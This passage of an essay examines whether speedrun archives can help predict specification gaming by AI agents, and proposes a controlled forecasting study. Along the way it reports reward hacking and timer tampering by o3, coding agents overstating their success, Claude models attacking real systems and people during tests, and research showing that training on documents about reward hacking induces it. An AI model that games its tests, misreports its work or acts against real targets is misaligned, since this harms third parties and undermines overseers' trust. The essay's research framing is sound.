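Runners who allow glitches want to see them, whereas developers who use inoculation prompting ask for a hack they do not want, only because they expect some hacks to get into the training anyway. In this respect, the prompt is closer to the TASVideos label "uses death to save time", which describes a run without recommending it.

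People can also give permission only for what belongs to them. Speedrunners can agree on the rules of their leaderboard because they are the ones competing on it. A developer can permit a model to tamper with the developer's own tests, but not to break into Hugging Face.

### Whether models tell a game from the world

METR suggests that models that say they would never cheat might still cheat in its tests because they treat the tests "more like a game". In a game, looking for an unexpected solution may be part of the challenge, and someone who takes money from the bank in *Monopoly* would not necessarily steal in real life. If models could reliably tell tests from real work, cheating in a test would be weaker evidence about how they behave in real work.

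o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs even when METR told it that the work would help medical researchers. METR admits that the story was contrived and that o3 could probably tell, so this does not settle the matter.

Some models have made the opposite mistake and taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. The models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models online. Human error was therefore partly to blame for the confusion, but Anthropic also faulted the models for reasoning in a biased way about signs that the internet was real and for acting recklessly.

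AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often (AISI, 2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also points out that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in the replays. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed that they were being tested.

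The result could mean that the model believed the person was real and attacked anyway, or that it doubted what it was told. In the replays, such doubt would have been correct, because the target was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found some support for both explanations. The model often attacked in situations where, if they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

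Even an honest belief that the target is probably simulated may not justify an attack. As with a risky trick in a race, a large possible loss calls for near certainty. If completing a test is worth 1 unit and attacking a real person does 100 units of harm, the agent would have to be more than 99% sure that its target is simulated, and invalid grounds could not justify that much confidence. Järviniemi and colleagues advise people who test models to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that nothing in the situation is real.

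## Whether speedrun archives can help predict specification gaming

People who test AI agents often learn about a shortcut only after a model has taken it. METR, for example, searched for suspiciously high scores, which could reveal a hack only after it had worked. Speedrunners have been recording shortcuts since the 1990s. If AI agents take similar ones, testers could study those records beforehand and close the loopholes they suggest.

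The case for doing this rests on four claims:

1. The archives record what a strong search finds under a fixed objective.
2. The same kinds of exploit recur in many games.
3. AI systems use those kinds of exploit too.
4. Knowing the archives helps people predict an AI system's exploits better than they could from existing lists of AI cases, such as Victoria Krakovna's *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018).

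The last claim doesn't follow from the others, because the lists may already cover everything useful.

### What the archives hold

Speedrun.com, the larger archive, has 5.4 million runs and 2.4 million registered users, according to Cook and colleagues. Players' attention is spread very unevenly across games. *Celeste* has 6,233 verified runs in its any% category, while two of the three small games that Cook and colleagues used to try out one of their programs have almost no speedrunners. An entry usually gives a time, a category and a video, so a researcher who wants to know which tricks a player used has to watch the run or find a guide to it.

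TASVideos has far fewer runs but much more detail on each. It keeps each run's input file, so a researcher can replay the run and stop at any frame. Authors often explain their choices in notes, as adelikat did for *The Oregon Trail*, and the site's staff add the labels for deaths, damage and glitches.

TASVideos also has labels for several less obvious techniques. "Heavy luck manipulation" means choosing inputs that make very unlikely events happen throughout a run. "Corrupts save data" covers tricks such as resetting the console while it is saving. Other labels mark runs that restart the game partway through to save time, and runs that aim for the best time on the game's own timer even though this makes them slower in real time.

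These labels are unreliable for counting exploits. The maker of a tool-assisted run of *Banjo-Kazooie: Grunty's Revenge* pointed out that the run lacked the labels for damage and death, although it used both to save time. Luck manipulation gets its label only if viewers can see it, so a count would miss the subtler cases.

Failed ideas are even harder to count. The record includes adelikat's plan to starve the family only because he chose to mention it. A run without the label "uses death to save time" could come from a game where dying never helps, or from an author who never tried it. So if 300 of 5,000 runs carried that label, it would not mean that dying is useful in 6% of games.

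The archives also favour runs that are fast and fun to watch. When someone beats a run on TASVideos, the new run normally replaces the old one, and a trick that was useful only on the old route may disappear with it. Authors sometimes choose a slower option because it is more entertaining. In a run of *Castlevania: Harmony of Dissonance*, the player leaves the fastest path to collect an item that displays damage, so that messages about critical hits fill the screen during boss fights. TASVideos labels such trade-offs, but someone studying optimisation would have to separate them from choices that save time.

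### How thoroughly players have searched

The fastest live run of *Super Mario Bros.* is two frames slower than the fastest tool-assisted run, which is the best evidence that the archives record a strong search for faster ways to finish the game.

An experiment with a language model seems to support this. In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly AI agents could finish all or part of nine games. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a complete 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.* and let it edit the inputs 200 times. It saved three frames, or a twentieth of a second. Merging two other fast runs produced a run 26 frames shorter than the faster of the two.

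Fujinuma and colleagues call the first run "near-optimal", but it dates from 2003 and TASVideos has since replaced it. The tiny improvement may therefore reflect the agent's limits as much as how little was left to find.

Even in this game, players didn't find what Polygon called the biggest glitch in its 40-year history until April 2026. The exploits in an archive are certainly possible, but there may be others that nobody has found yet. This matters more to a tester who wants assurance that a system has no other weaknesses than to one who wants a list of things to check.

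The objective can also change. Players ban tricks and open new categories when a discovery spoils a race, so the archives partly record what people were willing to allow.

The archives could be most useful for predicting what more capable agents will do. Cook and colleagues report that players first thought many tricks in *Super Mario Bros.* needed inputs too precise for a person. Some later became possible in live runs because players improved or found easier ways to set them up. A tool-assisted run can therefore show a shortcut years before anyone can use it live. Similarly, later agents might manage an exploit that is too difficult for today's agents.

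### Exploits that recur

Speedrunners already rely on exploits carrying over from one game to another. According to Cook and colleagues, a glitch hunter facing a new game will often start with whatever broke earlier ones, because many games are built on the same engine or on similar code. TASVideos can use a single set of labels for thousands of runs because many techniques recur. Its examples of runs that deliberately avoid corrupting save data, even though doing so would save time, include *EarthBound*, *Dragon Warrior 3* and *Pokémon Blue*. Damage boosts appear in games as different as *Castlevania* and *Quake*.

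Some of this recurrence arises because the labels are broad. "Takes damage to save time" could apply to almost any game in which characters have health. Someone who knows about the bat in *Castlevania* might reasonably look for damage boosts in an unfamiliar game, but would not know which enemy to stand next to.

Shared code is a more specific reason to expect the same exploit again, but it gives less support to predictions about other kinds of software. An accounting program and a platform game, for example, have little code in common. But programming tasks often share testing tools, so a trick such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything can work in many of them. Testers would be more likely to learn that trick from a list of AI cases than from a speedrun.

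### Pairing speedrun tricks with AI cases

The table below pairs types of exploit with AI cases. Several of the cases are familiar, such as o3's attack on the timer and the coding agents that overstated their success. Rogero describes four others:

- A boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race.
- A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer thought it had grabbed it.
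- A program that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken them, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.
- Claude Opus 4.8 often retrieved known solutions to programming problems. A model that reviewed its work judged that it had done this in 63% of its successes on one test.

A comment on another copy of Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, describes an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing, and could make a fireball vanish as it formed.

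| Type of exploit in the archives | Nearest AI case | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Dying to save time | An agent died to return to the entrance of a room in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Close |
| Using a fault in the game | A simulated robot slid along the ground instead of walking | Close |
| Playing for points instead of speed | The boat circled to collect bonuses | Close, though score runs are not speedruns |
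| Manipulating luck | An agent moved so that monsters did not fire | Partial: it used flaws in an imitation of the game |
| Choosing the game's own timer | o3 stopped a timer from waiting for the chip | Partial: runners agree on a timer, but o3 interfered with one |
| Corrupting memory | o3 took the answer from the running scoring program | Partial: o3 read data instead of corrupting it |
| Skipping most of the game | Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved known solutions | Partial: someone else had already done the work |
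| Taking damage to save time | None | No clear match |
| Corrupting save data | None | No clear match |
| Restarting the game partway through | None | No clear match |
| None | The claw only seemed to hold the ball | No match among accepted runs |
| None | Coding agents overstated their success | No match among accepted runs |
| None | The X-ray program recognised hospitals | No match |

Three of the ten types from the speedrun archives have a close match in AI systems, all in games or simulated physics. The resemblance is weaker when the AI system works on ordinary software.

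The cases with no match matter more for safety. The claw and the overconfident coding agents both misled people about what had happened. Speedrunners who splice their videos do this too, but moderators reject the spliced runs they detect, so the leaderboards leave out much of the behaviour that testers most need to anticipate. A collection of rejected runs, with notes on how moderators caught them, might be more useful than the records.

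The X-ray program shows another limit of speedrun archives. It learned to rely on a clue that worked in its training data but much less well on unfamiliar scans, without anyone choosing a route or breaking a rule. A speedrunner, by contrast, has no reason to care whether a quirk of one game exists in another.

The table also depends heavily on who fills it in. Restarting a console resembles an agent rerunning an unreliable test until it passes, so a determined reader could use that match to fill one of the gaps. Taking damage to save time could be matched with almost any sacrifice. Anyone who matches cases after seeing both columns can make the archives look more predictive than they would have been beforehand.

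### Rediscovering the spike jump

Experiments can avoid some of this hindsight by letting an agent play a game and seeing what it finds. Cook and colleagues tried this with the spike jump in a training game based on *Celeste*. The trick works there because the spikes kill only a character moving towards them, so a player can rise through them from below, touch the floor and jump away.

A program generated random button presses, played them in the game and scored the result. It changed its inputs only on every fifth frame, which made the search much smaller. After a short series of attempts, it found the spike jump.

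The program always started in a level designed to teach the spike jump, which helped it a great deal. Cook and colleagues warn that rediscovering a known glitch differs from glitch hunting. To make the program look for another way across, they would have to forbid the spike jump. That jump is hard to define because players can time it differently or mix in useless button presses. They suggest accepting only routes faster than the known one, or creating obstacles that nobody knows how to pass.

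Another program by Cook and colleagues could step forwards and backwards through a game one frame at a time, looking for unfamiliar situations. It worked on three games without changes to the games' code, but they report no new glitches from it. The *Q\*bert* agent that made the platforms blink is better evidence of discovery, since nobody had directed it towards that bug.

A program that finds a glitch also has to recognise that the glitch is useful. Cook and colleagues note that software testers mainly look for errors that would spoil a game for its players. A speedrunner may benefit from an error those testers would consider harmless. People who test AI systems have a similar problem, because an odd but harmless feature of a task can become an exploit once an agent finds a use for it.

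### What agents do when they race

In 2025, researchers held a contest in which AI agents raced to the first gym, an early milestone, in *Pokémon Emerald*. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 teams made valid entries and six finished. The winning agent took 40 minutes 13 seconds, compared with 18 minutes for the best human speedrunner and about 1 hour 22 minutes for average players.

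The winning team, Heatz, started with a language model that divided the journey into smaller goals and wrote a program for each. Neural networks then learned to imitate those programs and improved on them through reinforcement learning. The networks found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and moved through menus faster, none of which was written into the original programs.

Speedrunners do all of these things, so the result somewhat supports the claim that fast agents and fast players converge. But a sensible person trying to finish quickly would do them too, without having seen a speedrun. Karten and colleagues mention no glitches among the winning agent's improvements, so their results provide little evidence about whether agents find the surprising exploits for which an archive would be most useful.

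The second-placed team's experience also shows that an agent in a race may not be trained to minimise time. When the team tried penalties, including one for each step, the agent retreated to safe behaviour and stopped making progress. It did better with rewards for reaching milestones, exploring, earning money and healing. An archive of the fastest runs may be a poor guide to an agent trained on such a mixture of rewards, even if the agent's builders want a fast time.

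SpeedrunBench tested a wider range of games and used language models more directly. In one setting, the model wrote a complete list of inputs, received feedback on how far they got, and tried again, usually for 200 turns. Some attempts started from a slow but successful run and others from scratch.

Every model drove around the *Mario Kart 64* track normally, and none used the most striking shortcut, a trick in the record run that skips most of the track. None of them finished the race without a successful run to start from, and making small changes to that run may have kept them from looking for a completely different route.

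In *SuperTux*, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, starting from a slow run held the models back. Models that started with a run of 9,498 frames shortened it to between 8,412 and 9,428 frames. Five of the models that started without a run finished in 1,918 to 2,432 frames.

Fujinuma and colleagues then let some models test up to 200 versions per turn before submitting one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had only reached 9,428 frames from the slow run, now reached 1,847 from the same starting point, within 7% of the human record. Whether the model looked uninventive or highly competitive therefore depended on how often it could check its work.

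A tester who predicts exploits from an archive would have to consider how many tries the agent gets, because an agent with one attempt and an agent with 40,000 checks may behave very differently in the same environment. These experiments also didn't include Anthropic's Fable models, so the missing shortcut in *Mario Kart 64* is weak evidence about what the strongest models would do.

### When a match is only recall

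Language models have probably read speedrunning guides, forum threads and descriptions of glitches during training. If one of them uses a death warp, it may have remembered the trick instead of discovering that dying saves time. The overlap with speedruns would then be poor evidence that different optimisers tend to find the same exploits.

Some developers supply this knowledge deliberately. In the *Pokémon Emerald* contest, the team Deepest gave its agent a guidebook modelled on speedrunners' guidebooks. It specified where to go and which creature to choose for the first gym. The agent finished fifth, in just over two hours, but took fewer steps than any other finisher. Karten and colleagues list the guidebook among the agent's main features, so the agent's choice of creature doesn't count as an independent discovery.

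To measure the effect of familiarity, SpeedrunBench compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a lesser-known open-source game of the same kind. None of the ten models shortened the starting run of *Pokémon* by more than 1%. Two shortened the *Tuxemon* run by about 6% and 7%, while four never submitted a *Tuxemon* run that reached the first gym. Models that did well on one game did not tend to do well on the other (rank correlation −0.18).

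Fujinuma and colleagues consider this consistent with models having seen the popular game in training, but other explanations are possible. A correlation of −0.18 among ten models is too small to distinguish from zero, and the *Pokémon* ranking depended on tiny differences. The two starting runs may also have left different amounts of room for improvement.

*The Brave Wanderer* (2026), a blog post, describes a smaller but more vivid comparison. Claude Fable 5 played *Pokémon FireRed* and then a fan-made modification of it, which came out in January 2026 and was probably not in the model's training data. Claude had 2,000 actions in each game. In *FireRed*, it wrote down an item's name 141 turns before the game showed it, and it got about as far as a person would in two and a half to three hours. In the modified game, it got about as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes.

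The blogger played each game only once and acknowledges that the unofficial game begins in a harder maze. The proposed follow-up would keep the look and rules of *FireRed* but secretly rearrange its map. A model that relied on memory would go to the wrong places, while one that explored would have to cope with the new layout. The same method could distinguish exploits that a model remembers from those it discovers.

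Reading about an exploit could also make a model more likely to use one. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a related possibility at Anthropic in early 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used a language model to write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional Claude that often reward hacks and the other a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking but included no examples of a model doing it.

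They trained models of several sizes on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that offered some temptation to cheat. The largest model, called XL, reward hacked in 4.7% of its answers before this training, 9.1% after training on the set about the Claude that cheats, and 3.5% after training on the set about the Claude that doesn't. However, another of the larger models did not become more likely to cheat.

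Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model would overwrite the function that checked its code. A model trained on the cheating documents tried this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model without that training. More realistic training afterwards reduced the rate to about zero, although slight increases in milder forms of reward hacking remained.

This experiment gives only indirect evidence about speedrun archives. Its documents made claims about Claude itself, whereas a speedrunning guide describes a person playing a game. The documents also contained up to 150 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), and training went through all of them three times. A few forum threads about death warps would probably have a much smaller effect, if any.

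Recall is less of a problem for practical predictions, and a company testing its own chatbot may not need to rule it out. If language models copy exploits from the archives, reading the archives should help to predict what the models will do. Those predictions might fail for a robot controller or game-playing agent that was not trained on any text. Someone who wants to know whether optimisers naturally converge on the same exploits does have to rule out recall.

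### What the AI lists already offer

Even if speedruns resemble AI cases, testers may be able to learn most of the same lessons more directly from AI examples. Krakovna combined several earlier collections of specification gaming examples in AI into one list, meant to be comprehensive and up to date, and invited readers to submit more. The list includes only behaviour that is clearly a hack, so it leaves out agents that merely perform badly.

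The list has some of the same faults as the archives. It grew from examples that people noticed and chose to submit, so it can't show how often agents fail to exploit a task. A reviewer valued it as a "proof of concept" for explaining safety problems, which is a different purpose from forecasting. But every example involves an AI system, so the reader doesn't have to judge whether a safety margin in a game, such as a health bar, is comparable to one in a computer system, such as a backup.

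Speedrun notes might help by explaining when a sacrifice is worthwhile. Suppose a coding agent has 30 minutes per attempt, and a crash gives it a new attempt with all its files intact. A speedrunner would recognise the saved files as a checkpoint and the new 30 minutes as a full refill, and might predict that the agent will crash on purpose when its time runs low. The archives contain many variations on this tactic, with details about what the player keeps and how long it takes to reappear after dying.

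But someone who knew about the *Road Runner* and *Montezuma's Revenge* agents might make the same prediction, and so might someone who had no list but read the rules carefully. The archives are useful only if they help people make correct predictions that they would otherwise have missed.

Nobody appears to have directly tested, in published work, whether speedrun archives can help predict specification gaming. Cook and colleagues tested whether a program could find one known glitch, and the two speedrunning benchmarks measured how fast agents could play. None of these studies used an archive to predict an AI system's exploits and then compared the results with predictions made from a list of AI examples.

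### A fair test

A fair test would compare groups of people with similar experience of AI testing. One group would get only a description of each task. A second would also get a list of AI cases, and a third would get that list and a guide to speedrun exploits. A fourth could get the list and an equally long guide to something else, such as loopholes in sporting rules. If the fourth group did as well as the third, the benefit would probably come from thinking about loopholes in general, not from speedruns.

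The organisers would build new tasks and keep them off the internet until the test was over. Some should be games, but most should be programming or office work, because the claim concerns AI systems outside games. Cook and colleagues suggest that speedrunning competitions use unknown variants of a familiar game or make small changes that would ruin a memorised run. Either approach would also make it harder for language models to succeed by recall. The organisers shouldn't plant an exploit in every task, or forecasters could do well by always predicting one.

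Forecasters would submit their predictions before any agent attempted the tasks, and an outside organisation would keep them sealed from the people running the agents. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post prompted by the experiment of Hu and colleagues, recommends limiting public discussion of highly novel or catastrophic threats while sharing most other work openly. Sealing the predictions for a few months would fit that advice and also prevent an agent with internet access from finding them.

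Each prediction would have to be specific enough for someone else to check. "The agent will cheat" is too vague, while "the agent will copy the answer from line 40 of the scoring file" is too narrow. Rogero describes agents that looked for other ways to get answers after developers restricted the agents' access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rules should state in advance whether a forecaster who predicted copying from GitHub gets credit when the agent copies from another site.

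The organisers would run several language models, along with reinforcement learning agents that had not been trained on text. If the speedrun guide improved predictions only for the language models, a likely explanation would be that they were reproducing speedrun tricks from their training text. If it improved predictions for both, that would suggest the guide describes something more general about optimisation. Every agent of the same type should have the same number of attempts and checks, because these made a large difference in *SuperTux*.

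Judges who did not know which group had made which prediction would examine the agents' work and list every exploit they found, as well as the tasks in which an agent found none. Two judges could examine each attempt separately, because people who know about speedrunning may be quicker to interpret an ordinary crash as a death warp.

Suppose the agents use 50 different exploits, and each correct prediction identifies a different one. The results for three of the groups might look like this:

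| What the group read | Predictions | Correct | False alarms | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions only | 80 | 12 | 68 | 38 |
| AI list | 100 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| AI list and speedrun guide | 180 | 26 | 154 | 24 |

In these invented results, the speedrun guide helps people find six more exploits than the AI list alone. It also leads to 74 more false alarms, and the share of correct predictions falls from 20% to 14%. If each prediction takes half an hour to check, the 80 extra predictions take 40 hours, or nearly seven hours for each additional exploit. The extra checking would be worthwhile if an exploit could destroy a company's records, but perhaps not if it only spoiled a practice test.

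A difference of six out of 50 could easily be luck. The organisers would need many more exploits, spread over many tasks, before drawing a conclusion. They should also decide beforehand how large an improvement would count as success, so that nobody can choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

A group can find more exploits just by making more guesses, so a second stage could test judgement separately. After the groups submitted their ideas, the organisers would combine all the predictions into one list and ask every forecaster to give each one a probability. They could score each answer by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the exploit occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores would be better, and this method would penalise confident false alarms much more than cautious ones. A forecaster who gave an exploit 80% would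 score 0.04 if it occurred and 0.64 if it did not.

The organisers could publish everything once the agents had finished, including the predictions that failed. Later models' training data might then include descriptions of the tasks, so anyone repeating the test would have to build new ones.
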